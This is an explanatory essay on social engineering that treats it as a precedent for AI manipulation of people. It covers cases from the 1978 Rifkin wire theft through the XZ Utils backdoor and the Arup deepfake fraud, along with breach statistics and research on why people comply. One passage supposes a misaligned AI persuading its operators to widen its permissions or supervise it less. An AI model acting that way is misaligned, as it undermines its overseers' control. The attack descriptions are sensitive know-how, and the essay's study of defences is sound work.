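# Social engineering as a precedent for AI manipulation of people

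## What is social engineering, and how does an attack on a person work?

Social engineering, in computer security, is the practice of getting a person to grant access, reveal information or take an action by deceiving or pressuring them. The person on the receiving end is the target. Usually the target holds something the attacker lacks: a password, the authority to release a payment, or just a desk on the right side of a locked door. (The phrase has an older meaning in political writing, the planned reshaping of a society, which is unrelated.)

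In technical hacking, an intruder exploits a software flaw to make a system do something its designers never intended. In social engineering, the system can work perfectly, because an authorised person gives it a valid instruction after being deceived about the reason for it. Many intrusions combine the two, since tricking someone into opening a file achieves little unless the file then does harm.

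Social engineering overlaps with ordinary fraud. Both rely on deception, and prosecutors often charge social engineers with fraud. The main difference is what the target controls. A swindler who sells a pensioner worthless shares wants the pensioner's own money, while a social engineer more often deceives someone who guards what belongs to somebody else, and the deception may be one step in a longer scheme. A clerk or receptionist loses nothing personally when they agree to a request, so they may have less reason to be suspicious than an owner would.

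The definition of social engineering has to exclude honest persuasion, which also changes what people do. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by argument or appeal, honest or not. Deception means causing a false belief, by false statements or by leaving things out. Manipulation means influence that works by deception, pressure or exploiting weaknesses in judgement, and social engineering is manipulation aimed at a safeguard. Some practitioners define social engineering more loosely, as any influence on what a person does, whether or not the action is good for them. That definition is too broad to be useful, because it would count a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking as a social engineer.

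A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the target knew who was asking and why. An employee who argues for an exception to a rule under her own name and for her real reasons has deceived nobody, even if she is wrong and gets the exception. The test misses open threats, which work on people who know who is making them, so the definition includes pressure as well as deception.

### The main forms

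In a pretext call, the attacker phones the target using a pretext, an invented identity and story that make the request seem normal. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a password or to get the target to open a link or file. The story that gives the target a reason to act is called the lure. Spear phishing tailors the lure to one target by drawing on that person's work or acquaintances. Voice phishing is phishing by phone call or voice message, so it overlaps heavily with the pretext call. In-person impersonation involves going to the building posing as, for example, a courier or technician, and relying on somebody to hold the door.

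### The stages of an attack

Most attacks go through the same stages: the attacker researches the target, invents a pretext, makes contact, builds trust or pressure, makes the request, and exits. The stages can overlap, and a simple phishing message combines several of them in a few lines of text. In a 1978 bank theft, the stages were spread out, and the record is detailed enough to see what the attacker needed at each one and what might have stopped him.

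On 25 October 1978 Stanley Mark Rifkin, a 32-year-old computer consultant, phoned Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles and got it to send $10.2 million to an account in New York. Time's *The Ultimate Heist*, published that November, called the theft the largest bank robbery in US history. Rifkin carried no weapon and, according to the FBI, never touched the money.

An attacker starts with research because he has to know who handles the kind of request he plans to make, what a normal request sounds like, and what proof the staff ask for. This was easier for Rifkin because one of his clients serviced the bank's computers, so people at headquarters recognized him. According to an unsigned encyclopaedia entry, *Stanley Mark Rifkin*, the client was developing a backup system for the wire room, the office that sent money to other banks. Rifkin reportedly learned there how transfers worked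 and noticed that staff often wrote down the day's code. The entry is a weak source, but it is consistent with the better ones.

Rifkin still needed the code, which the bank changed every day. On the day of the theft he took an unmarked elevator down to the wire room and, according to Time, talked his way in. Taber (1978), in *On Computer Crime (Senate Bill S. 240)*, wrote that he got the code by watching the teletype operators at work, in an area he should never have been able to enter. Getting the code this way was a small act of social engineering, done in person, and the larger one depended on it. The daily change would have made the stolen code worthless by the next day, but Rifkin used it within hours.

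Ordinary precautions could have stopped him. *Security in Electronic Funds Transfer*, a 1982 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, recommended strict limits on access to funds and data, and full records of who had access and when. It also suggested dividing the work so that few people knew all the procedures, but acknowledged that this was often difficult because electronic transfer inherently joins the steps together. At Security Pacific, it might have been enough for someone at the wire room door to ask a familiar consultant what he was doing there.

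A good pretext gives the attacker an identity that the target half expects to hear from and that accounts for the request. Rifkin became "Mike Hansen" of the bank's international division. The name was fictional, so a list of the officers entitled to order transfers would have exposed it, provided that the clerk had such a list and looked. (An attacker who borrows a real officer's name gets past that check.)

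He also used a second pretext, on the people who would take the money. Time reported that in early October he approached a respected Los Angeles diamond dealer and claimed to represent a company called Coast Diamond Distributors. The dealer placed an order with Russalmaz, a Soviet firm that sold diamonds from an office in Geneva. On 14 October, eleven days before the bank lost any money, Russalmaz received a message from a "Mr. Nelson" of Security Pacific confirming that the buyer could pay. The FBI had not identified Nelson when the magazine went to press.

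To make contact, an attacker wants a channel on which the target routinely takes instructions and which reveals little about who is on the other end. The telephone met both requirements. The natural defence is a second-channel check, confirming a request by a route the requester did not supply. Here that would have meant ringing the international division on a number from the bank's own directory and asking for Mr Hansen. Neither Time nor Taber mentions such a call.

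Then the target has to believe the story, or feel unable to question it. Some attackers spend a long time charming the target or invent an emergency. As far as the published accounts show, Rifkin did neither; he recited the security codes. Anyone who had learned the codes could have done the same, but the staff assumed he was entitled to know them. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested splitting critical data between two or more people. Its suggestion was about encryption keys, but it also addresses this weakness, since a glimpse of one operator's desk would no longer be enough.

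According to Taber, Rifkin gave the wrong account number on his first call, got the right one from bank officials, and called again. Taber includes this in a footnote as an amusing detail and gives no source, while Time reports that the order went through without a problem. If it is true, it is the most instructive moment in the case, because the mistake should have counted against Rifkin, but the staff had already accepted him as a colleague, so they treated it as a colleague's slip and helped him fix it.

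The request itself has to look like everyday business. Rifkin's request for $10.2 million did, because Security Pacific routinely moved large sums. Time reported that the bank made about 1,500 transfers a day, worth up to $4 billion in total. The average on the busiest days was therefore roughly $2.7 million, so Rifkin asked for about four times the average and about a quarter of one per cent of the day's total. Large transfers were normal at other banks too. *Computer Crime* (Colton, Tien and colleagues, 1982), a study for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, found that the average transfer on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for payments between banks, exceeded $1.8 million in 1980.

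A rule that a second person must approve any payment above a set size could have caught the order, but it would also have delayed many legitimate ones. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged a similar problem with tighter checks on customers, which would sometimes turn away the rightful user. Most security procedures involve this tradeoff, and an attacker benefits wherever an organisation has chosen speed over security.

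To get away with it, the attacker needs time before anyone notices and a way to turn the gain into something he can use. Rifkin had eight days, because the bank did not know it had lost the money until the FBI told it. Transaction logs and regular reviews of account activity, both on the Office of Technology Assessment's list, belong to this stage. They come too late to prevent the transfer, but they shorten the time before the bank notices it.

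The diamonds were the other part of Rifkin's plan to get away with the money. On 26 October a man using the Los Angeles dealer's name spent the day choosing stones at the Geneva office. He returned the next day with a companion and agreed to pay $8.1 million for 43,200 carats. The dealer denied any part in the Geneva deal, and the FBI believed him. Rifkin was caught because he tried to sell the diamonds. He sold twelve to a Beverly Hills jeweller for $12,000, then flew to Rochester to look for more buyers through a former business associate, who tipped off the FBI. Agents arrested him on 5 November in a friend's apartment, with about 40 packets of diamonds in a suitcase.

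He pleaded guilty to two counts of wire fraud, and in March 1979 a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison, according to *Computer thief jailed* (1979), a Reuters dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. When he asked for probation, he had offered to teach bank officials how to prevent such thefts. But while on bail he had plotted to take about $44 million from another bank, which cannot have helped his plea, though the charges over that plot were later dropped.

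People argued at the time about whether this was a computer crime, a question that bears on what social engineering is. *The Investigation of Computer Crime* (Becker, 1980), a guide for US investigators, reports that a vice president of the bank said the theft had involved "no hardware more sophisticated than a telephone". Becker, a Los Angeles prosecutor, thought the bank was playing down the role of computers to protect confidence in them, and he wrote that Rifkin had penetrated a computer system. Taber agreed with the bank, but he also had an interest in the answer, since he was an IBM programmer arguing against a bill on computer crime.

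Taber seems to be right on the facts, since nobody describes Rifkin tampering with a machine. But the theft did depend on a network that could move millions on one instruction. Colton and colleagues' definition accommodates both points. It includes any crime that would not have happened without an electronic transfer system. They then sorted these crimes by what failed, with separate categories for hardware, software and the institution's internal procedures. Rifkin's theft belongs under internal procedures, because the equipment carried out a properly coded order from the bank's own staff, as a better computer would also have done.

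### Short and long attacks

Rifkin prepared for weeks, but the people he deceived decided within a phone call or two. This was a short attack, one that succeeds or fails within one or two calls or messages. Most phishing works this way. The target has little information and little time, and the attacker only has to seem genuine for a few minutes.

Some attackers build trust over months or years. *NASA Employees Duped in Chinese Phishing Scheme Targeting U.S. Defense Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a case that NASA's inspector general described in April 2026. A Chinese national posed as US engineers in a spear-phishing campaign against NASA, universities, companies and other government bodies. For years, NASA employees and their research partners emailed him sensitive defence technology, believing they were sharing software with colleagues. The US Department of Justice had announced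 charges against a man named Song Wu in September 2024.

Short and long attacks call for different defences. A bank can stop a short attack with a rule that applies at the moment of the request, such as the call back to the international division. In a long attack, the target has dealt with this person before and seen nothing go wrong, so the next request hardly seems to need checking. That history feels like the target's own evidence, even though the attacker supplied all of it. A check still works if someone makes it; a message to the real engineer at an address NASA already held would probably have ended the deception.

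A long attack takes up a skilled person's time, and every further exchange is another chance for the attacker to make a mistake. A human attacker therefore has reason to save long attacks for targets that justify the effort.

That limit may not apply to an AI system, which can already be in conversation with the same people all day as part of its job. An operator is a person who runs, supervises or works alongside such a system and can change what it is allowed to do. A misaligned AI pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend, and its operators could help it towards that goal by giving it wider permissions or supervising it less. The consultant who posed as Mike Hansen used a stolen code to talk his way past a bank's security in an afternoon. An AI would not need a false identity, because its operators would already know it and expect it to ask for things.

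## What do fifty years of recorded attacks show?

Since Stanley Rifkin phoned Security Pacific in 1978, attackers have used the same approach over email, chat and video, and the largest losses have grown from millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. The public accounts of these attacks come mostly from company statements and official inquiries, though a few come from the attackers, who had reasons to make themselves look good.

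### From phone calls to mass mailings

Kevin Mitnick spent much of the 1980s and early 1990s phoning the staff of telephone and computer companies, posing as a colleague and asking for passwords, manuals or source code (the program text that programmers write). In his memoir, *Ghost in the Wires* (2011), he describes ringing Motorola for the source code of a new mobile phone. The project manager was on holiday, and her voicemail greeting named the woman standing in for her. Mitnick told the stand-in that he worked at another Motorola site and that the manager had promised him the code before she left. The stand-in tried to send the files, but the transfer failed because the address he had given her was outside the company's network. She asked her security manager about it and came back with that manager's own login for the server used to send files outside the network.

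Someone at Motorola noticed the problem and took it to the right person, who treated it as a technical fault and fixed it. Nobody phoned the other site to ask whether the caller worked there. This account comes from Mitnick, who later made his living as a security consultant, so he probably embellished it a little. The FBI arrested him in February 1995, after a researcher whose computers he had broken into helped trace his mobile phone. His victims estimated their losses at close to $300 million, largely by counting what the copied software had cost to develop. The judge took into account how little he was likely to earn and ordered him to repay $4,125.

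America Online (AOL), a leading US internet provider of the mid-1990s, gave attackers a way to reach strangers in seconds. People who wanted free accounts signed up with made-up card numbers until AOL began checking the numbers, then turned to stealing accounts from paying subscribers. They posed as AOL staff in instant messages, claimed there was a problem with the subscriber's records, and asked for the password. Users called this phishing, a word that appears in newsgroup posts from early 1996. Its spelling refers to "phreaking", the older hobby of manipulating the telephone network. A program called AOHell soon sent the messages automatically. Subscribers had no easy way to confirm that a message came from AOL, and many were too new to the internet to know that its staff would never ask for a password. The losses were small and spread across many people, and no good total exists.

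The ILOVEYOU worm of 4 May 2000 deceived people without the attacker having to talk to them. It arrived as an email with that subject line and an attachment that looked like a text file, because Windows by default hid the last part of the file's name, which would have shown that it was a program. Anyone who opened it lost files, and the worm sent the same message to everyone in their address book. Most recipients therefore got it from someone they knew, and checking the sender's address only reassured them, because the address was genuine. Asking the friend whether they had meant to send it would have worked. The worm was discovered within hours because it jammed mail systems, and the House of Commons in London was among those that shut theirs down. Estimates of the damage usually fall between $5 billion and $10 billion, but they rest mostly on guesses about lost working time. The worm's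 creator, a former computing student in Manila, never stood trial because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. He said years later that he had wanted other people's passwords so that he could get online for free.

In March 2011 someone sent two small groups of employees at RSA, a US security company, an email with a spreadsheet called "2011 Recruitment Plan". RSA later said that these employees would not have seemed like valuable targets. The mail filter put the message in the junk folder, but one employee retrieved it and opened the spreadsheet. It exploited a software flaw that had no fix at the time, and the intruders used that employee's computer to reach data about SecurID, the login tokens that RSA sold to banks and defence contractors. RSA's security staff spotted the intrusion in progress, but too late to stop the theft. EMC, RSA's parent company, spent $66 million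 dealing with the consequences, and RSA later acknowledged that intruders had used the stolen data in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin.

### Help desks and familiar faces

Attackers led by a Florida teenager took over prominent Twitter accounts on 15 July 2020 after phoning employees and claiming to be from the company's IT help desk. Staff were working from home because of the pandemic, and many were having trouble with the remote-access software, so they had reason to expect a call about it. The callers sent employees to a fake copy of the login page and entered what they typed, including the second login step, into the real one. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated, found that some employees reported the calls to Twitter's fraud team. At least one believed the callers, which was enough to give the attackers access to internal tools. They targeted 130 accounts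 and posted from 45 of them, including those of Barack Obama and Joe Biden, asking for bitcoin. The posts were public, so people noticed within minutes. The attackers took about $118,000, a small sum given that control of those accounts could have been used to move markets or start a diplomatic crisis.

In September 2023, attackers called the help desk at MGM Resorts, a US casino company. According to an account that apparently came from the attackers, they found an employee on LinkedIn and spent about ten minutes on the phone posing as that person to get the login reset. MGM has not published its own version of the call. Its staff noticed the intruders and shut systems down, which stopped slot machines and guests' room keys from working. MGM refused to pay a ransom and put the damage at about $100 million, nearly all of it lost business.

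Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, suffered a similar attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party, and that they had the details of the person they were impersonating. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in operating profit before insurance. After such losses, a chairman has an obvious reason to call an attack sophisticated. But the intruders' knowledge of personal details matters, because many help desks ask for such details to decide whether a caller is genuine. Neither company has published enough to show which check its help desk made.

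Arup, a British engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) to fraud in early 2024. A finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction in the name of the chief financial officer in London. He suspected phishing, but stopped worrying after he joined a video call and saw the finance chief and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was a fake made from public footage. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only when he later checked with head office. Staff are taught to check a doubtful email by talking to the sender, and he had done roughly that, but the invitation to the call came from the people he doubted. A second-channel check, in this case a call to London on a number Arup already had, would probably have stopped the fraud before the first transfer.

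### XZ Utils

All these attacks depended on at most a few hours' contact with the target. The attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in most Linux systems, lasted well over two years. In 2021 Lasse Collin maintained the program alone and unpaid, deciding which changes to accept and publishing each release. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public mailing lists and the project's change history. No other long attack has a public record that readers can follow message by message.

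Someone using the name Jia Tan first sent the project a small patch on 29 October 2021. That patch and the ones that followed were harmless. On 22 April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version. Collin replied the same day, apologised for being slow, and volunteered that his own resources were too limited, so Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

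The messages got harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and the project was an unpaid hobby. A week later Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens said he was sorry about the mental health problems and, in the same email, suggested that Collin hand over some of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. The timeline lists seven messages from the two complainers over two months.

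Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, treats them and Jia Tan as three identities working together to influence Collin. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, are more cautious. They examined about a thousand changes to the program, along with the project's messages, and found other accounts that behaved suspiciously but no direct link between those accounts and Jia Tan.

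The effect of the pressure is also uncertain. Cox concludes that it worked. But Collin himself raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan, in answer to a polite question and before the worst of the emails. He had good reason to, because Jia Tan was doing useful work that nobody else had offered to do. The complaints may have mattered most by making any delay look selfish. Collin saw an impatient community and a competent volunteer, and he had no way of knowing that one attacker might be behind both.

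The handover then went in small steps. Jia Tan began answering questions about the next release in September 2022 and could change the code directly by the end of the year. Collin published his last release before the attack in January 2023. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022. Bug reports now went to an address Collin and Jia Tan shared, and Jia Tan arranged to receive the findings of Google's automated testing service as well. Anyone who noticed something odd was therefore likely to report it to the attacker. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. Przymus and Durieux found that most of the contributions were to documentation and translations, work that builds a reputation and that few people inspect closely.

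XZ Utils was a useful target because several versions of Linux modify the program that handles remote logins so that it indirectly loads a piece of XZ Utils. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way in, disguised as sample files like those the project had always used for testing. (Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious change a month earlier.) The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so anyone reading the public code would not have seen it. On an affected machine, the holder of a secret key could have run commands without logging in.

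Jia Tan then lobbied the people who assemble Fedora and Ubuntu to include the new version, while "Hans Jansen", another identity with no history, did the same at Debian. They were in a hurry, perhaps because the developers of another component had, for unrelated reasons, started on a change that would have cut the link to the login program.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He made the attack public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He explained that logins on his test machine had been using too much processor time, and that a failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, and remarked that he was not a security researcher. The backdoored versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case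 in which anyone used the backdoor, so the harm was mainly the extra work it caused, including Collin's review of almost three years of changes. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

It is hard to name a check that Collin skipped. Open-source projects routinely accept work from people who give only a screen name, and two and a half years of good patches is better evidence of character than most employers get. Nobody compared the packaged release with the public code, but the two normally differ a little, so a comparison might not have raised suspicion. The usual safeguard when one person makes all the decisions is to add a second person, but here the attacker took that role.

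In a case disclosed in April 2026, a man posed as US engineers to get defence software from NASA staff, and he relied on the same kind of familiarity for years.

### How common are these attacks?

The broadest annual count is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Social engineering was the third most common type of breach, at 16 per cent, or about 3,800 cases. Attackers got in through phishing in 16 per cent of breaches and through pretexting, Verizon's term for a live exchange with the target, in 6 per cent. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 31 per cent.

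The same source reports a "human element" in 62 per cent of breaches, a much larger number that gets more attention. Verizon counts every breach in which a person contributed without meaning to, including through mistakes such as a badly configured server, and leaves out employees who steal on purpose. People often quote the figure as if it were the share of attacks that begin by fooling somebody. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition, when the total was 60 per cent. Misuse of login details was present in 32 per cent of breaches, social engineering in 23 per cent, errors in 14 per cent and contact with malicious software in 7 per cent. These categories overlap, so they add up to more than the total, but on these figures well under half of the human-element breaches involved deceiving anyone.

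Verizon's report also leaves out much social engineering. It defines a breach as data reaching someone unauthorised, so a fraud like Arup's, which took money, may not count. It excludes attacks on private individuals. In an appendix, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading any of the report's percentages as an organisation's chance of an attack, because each describes only breaches that succeeded, were noticed, and were known to one of the report's contributors.

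The usual source for financial losses is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which totals the complaints the public makes to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received just over a million complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. Phishing and similar impersonation accounted for the most complaints, 191,561, but only $216 million in losses, or about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster gets a company to send a payment to the wrong account, accounted for 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, or about $123,000 per complaint.

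That contrast exists partly because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. When a phishing message leads to a fraudulent payment, the whole loss may appear under business email compromise. Much of the $20.9 billion also falls outside what security professionals call social engineering. The largest category, at $8.6 billion, is investment fraud, in which victims mostly hand over their own savings.

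The FBI's figures for attacks on companies are certainly too low. Its total for ransomware, in which criminals lock up a company's files and demand payment, was $32 million for the year. MGM alone lost three times that in 2023, nearly all of it from lost business. The FBI explains that the ransomware figure leaves out lost business, staff time, equipment, repair costs and complaints made directly to its field offices, and that some companies report no amount.

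IBM's yearly study, which estimates the full cost of a breach to the organisation, covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ASIS International's summary, *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, attackers used voice or text-message phishing in 17 per cent of the attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million, and other social engineering, such as posing as help-desk staff, in 13 per cent, at $5.23 million. Those shares are close to Verizon's, though the categories differ and the sample is much smaller. Deceiving a person probably plays a part in roughly a sixth to a third of the breaches that organisations discover.

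### Why the famous cases give no success rate

None of these numbers measures how often an attempt works. That would require counting the failures, which mostly leave no trace beyond a deleted email or a caller who hung up. Verizon's data from mail filters gives some sense of how many there are. It covers about 3.7 billion blocked email attacks, 80 per cent of them plain phishing, compared with some 3,800 breaches, or roughly a million blocked messages for each breach. The ratio shows how small a part of the activity becomes a recorded case, but it is not a success rate, because the two counts come from different organisations and the blocked messages never reached the people they were meant to deceive.

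Failed attacks are rarely published. In April 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) reported that the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used web software, had intercepted what looked like a takeover attempt similar to the one on XZ. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Leaders Warn of XZ Utils-Like Takeover Attempts*, emails with different names but similar wording had asked for an urgent update to one project to fix "critical vulnerabilities". The emails gave no details of the vulnerabilities and demanded that the sender be made a maintainer. ITPro's *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount as open source devs targeted* adds that the foundation recognised the pattern in two other projects.

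The alert came out 17 days after Freund's message. Without the XZ affair, the recipients might well have taken the emails for ordinary rudeness, and few other people would have heard of them. The emails also went to a foundation whose council could discuss them, whereas Collin had read his alone. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that the approach that worked on Collin is less effective against a group.

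The record is also biased in the other direction, because the most successful attacks may never be discovered. Freund noticed the backdoor because it used extra processor time while he was measuring something else. A backdoor that used no extra time might still be in place, and nobody knows how many such cases there are. Long attacks are probably missed more often than short ones, because an attacker posing as a helpful colleague doesn't show up in the accounts the way a $25 million theft does.

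The sample is also biased because people remember attacks with a huge loss, a well-known name or a new trick, so a list of famous cases will overrepresent all three. Such a list is good evidence that a particular method can work on competent people, but not of how often it does.

### What recurs and what has changed

| Case | Who was approached | What was asked | Check skipped or lacking | How it came out | Reported cost |
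|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola, early 1990s | A manager's stand-in | Source code | A call to the caller's supposed office | Mitnick's arrest and later memoir | Disputed |
| AOL, mid-1990s | Subscribers | Passwords | No easy way to confirm the sender | Misused accounts | No good total |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Anyone with email | To open a file | Asking the sender | Jammed mail systems | $5–10 billion, loosely estimated |
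| RSA, 2011 | Two small staff groups | To open a spreadsheet | Junk filter overridden | RSA's own monitoring | $66 million |
| Twitter, 2020 | Staff working from home | To log in | A call back to the real help desk | Public posts | About $118,000 stolen |
| Arup, 2024 | A finance employee | 15 payments | A call to London on a known number | Later check with head office | About $25 million |
| MGM, 2023 | Help desk | A login reset | Firm proof of the caller's identity | Staff noticed intruders | About $100 million |
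| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | A third party | Access as a known person | Not published in detail | Disrupted systems | About £300 million |
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | A lone maintainer | A share of control | Independent review of releases | Slow logins | Mainly labour |
| NASA, disclosed 2026 | Staff and research partners | Defence software | A message to the real engineer | Official investigation | Sensitive technology |

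Most of the requests in these cases were routine. Help desks reset logins, finance staff make payments, and maintainers who are short of time look for help, so a rule against strange requests would have caught few of them. In a common recent scheme that Verizon describes, attackers also create the need for the request. They flood an employee's inbox with junk, then send a chat message posing as the help desk and offer to fix the problem if the employee shares their screen. The attackers use tools the company has approved, so security software has little to detect.

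Attackers also exploit the procedures organisations use when the normal ones can't be followed. A login reset is meant for people who cannot prove who they are in the normal way, so it has to be easier to pass than the login itself. Even an elaborate login therefore protects very little if someone can get around it with a ten-minute call. Arup's payments were supposedly too confidential for normal channels, and Mitnick relied on a manager's absence. Organisations cannot just abolish these exceptions, because employees lose their phones and managers go on holiday.

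Many of the targets made the decision alone. Collin had no colleague to ask, Twitter's staff were at home, and the supposed secrecy of the Arup transaction discouraged the employee from mentioning it to anyone nearby. Mitnick's target at Motorola did consult somebody, so isolation doesn't explain every case. In several cases there was also a warning. RSA's filter flagged the email, the Arup employee was suspicious, and some of Twitter's staff reported the calls. The failure came afterwards, when somebody had to act on the doubt without relying on the attacker's answer to it.

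Attackers can now reach far more people with far less effort than when Rifkin took an elevator to the wire room. With AOHell and ILOVEYOU, approaching one more person took almost no extra effort, but everyone received the same words. Language models largely remove that limitation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups it had caught misusing them for hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. When they sought help with getting into a system, phishing was the most common method, at 44 per cent.

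Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in years, and Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not be succeeding more often against organisations. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin, because phishing's share can stay flat while the number of phishing attacks rises, if other kinds rise as fast, and the breach data stop in October 2025. Language models may change long attacks more than they change mass phishing. Przymus and Durieux point out that Jia Tan seems to have used automatic tools for translations and small corrections, and that language models could now produce years of such credible work at much lower cost.

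Attackers are also using the telephone again. Verizon found that 41 per cent of social engineering breaches did not rely on email alone. In simulated phishing, the tests that companies run on their own staff, the median failure rate was 1.4 per cent by email and about 2 per cent by voice or text message, although the second figure comes from only 35 campaigns, compared with more than 8,000 for email.

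Faked voices and faces are the newest change and the hardest to measure. The FBI tagged 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, but the tag means only that the complaint mentioned AI. It would include a bogus investment in an AI company and miss a cloned voice that the victim never recognised as fake. Arup remains the clearest case of what such fakes change in practice. For decades the sensible way to check a doubtful email was to speak to the apparent sender, and hearing or seeing them was enough. Now that check is reliable only if the target places the call, to a number that did not come from whoever made the request.

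## Why do people comply with requests they should refuse?

The finance employee at Arup and the help-desk staff at MGM were doing familiar work when they complied with the attackers' requests. Writers on social engineering usually explain such mistakes with a list of levers, which are features of a request that make people more likely to agree to it regardless of its merits. Researchers have tested some of these levers on people who did not know they were in an experiment, and the results only partly support the lists.

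### Two lists of levers

The better-known list comes from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, who set out six principles of influence in a 1980s book about how salespeople and other professional persuaders win agreement. The principles cover honest persuasion as well as manipulation, and most of them are sensible rules of thumb. For example, experts usually know more than other people, and a full restaurant is usually better than an empty one, so attackers pose as experts or fake popularity to gain people's trust.

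Paul Wilson's list, by contrast, began with confidence tricks. From 2006 he played them on members of the public for *The Real Hustle*, a BBC programme that filmed the victims with hidden cameras and then returned their money. He and Frank Stajano, a security researcher at Cambridge, drew seven principles from several hundred of these scams, describing the habits that scammers exploit. In *Understanding scam victims* (2009), they argued that people who design secure systems should plan for these habits instead of blaming gullible users.

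| Cialdini | Stajano and Wilson | The idea |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Social compliance | People rarely question someone who seems entitled to give orders |
| Social proof | Herd | People relax when others appear to be doing the same thing |
| Scarcity | Time | A limited offer or a deadline makes people decide with less thought |
| Liking | Partly distraction, partly need and greed | People say yes more readily to those they know, like or resemble |
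| Reciprocation | None | People feel they owe something to anyone who has done them a favour |
| Commitment and consistency | None | People want to act in line with what they have already said or done |
| None | Distraction | People absorbed in one thing miss what happens beside it |
| None | Need and greed | People seldom question an offer of something they badly want |
| None | Dishonesty | Victims who have done something shady are reluctant to seek help |
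| None | Deception | People take things and strangers to be what they appear to be |

Stajano and Wilson pointed out the overlaps themselves. Scarcity and time match less closely than the table suggests, since a shortage makes something look more valuable, while a deadline only hurries the decision. Their deception principle explains little because, as they admit, practically every scam involves deception. In a 2011 version, they replaced it with kindness, people's willingness to help a stranger, which fits a help desk rather well.

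One of Stajano and Wilson's scams shows how hard it is to separate people's reasons for complying. A man came to a house to buy a car, and as soon as he had paid, two fake policemen burst in and "arrested" the seller. Wilson, playing one of them, told the buyer to stay in his seat or face arrest, then drove off in the car. The man sat there for more than 20 minutes. Stajano and Wilson classify this mainly as social compliance, but the man was also frightened and desperate to clear his name, and nobody can say which of these made him stay.

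They acknowledge that a television show is not a controlled experiment. The show's producers also had a reason to leave out failures. When the team set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one woman refused to give hers, and the producer cut her from the episode over Wilson's protests.

### Orders by telephone

The experiment that most resembles a pretext call took place in a hospital. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling published it in 1966, and Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes it. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 milligrams, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

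In one experiment, a caller using the name Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses and told each of them to give a patient a drug. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's list. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give it. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was. The drug was a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

Interviews after Hofling's study suggest that obedience, the usual explanation, does not fully account for why the nurses complied. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, so although they may have deferred to the caller, they did not knowingly exceed the dose limit on the label. The others had noticed and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often phoned in orders and got annoyed when anyone refused, so Dr Smith was asking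 them to break a rule that staff routinely broke. Hofling ran only one version of the call, so he could not separate the effect of the caller's title from that of the hurry, the routine or the unfamiliar drug.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment with 18 nurses, and only two prepared to give the overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. A known doctor should have had at least as much authority as a stranger, so weaker authority is unlikely to explain the drop in compliance. More probably the nurses refused because they knew what too much Valium does, or because someone nearby agreed that the order was odd. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching material, credits the chance to discuss the decision. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, eleven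 years after Hofling's experiment, so we can't tell from their results which difference mattered.

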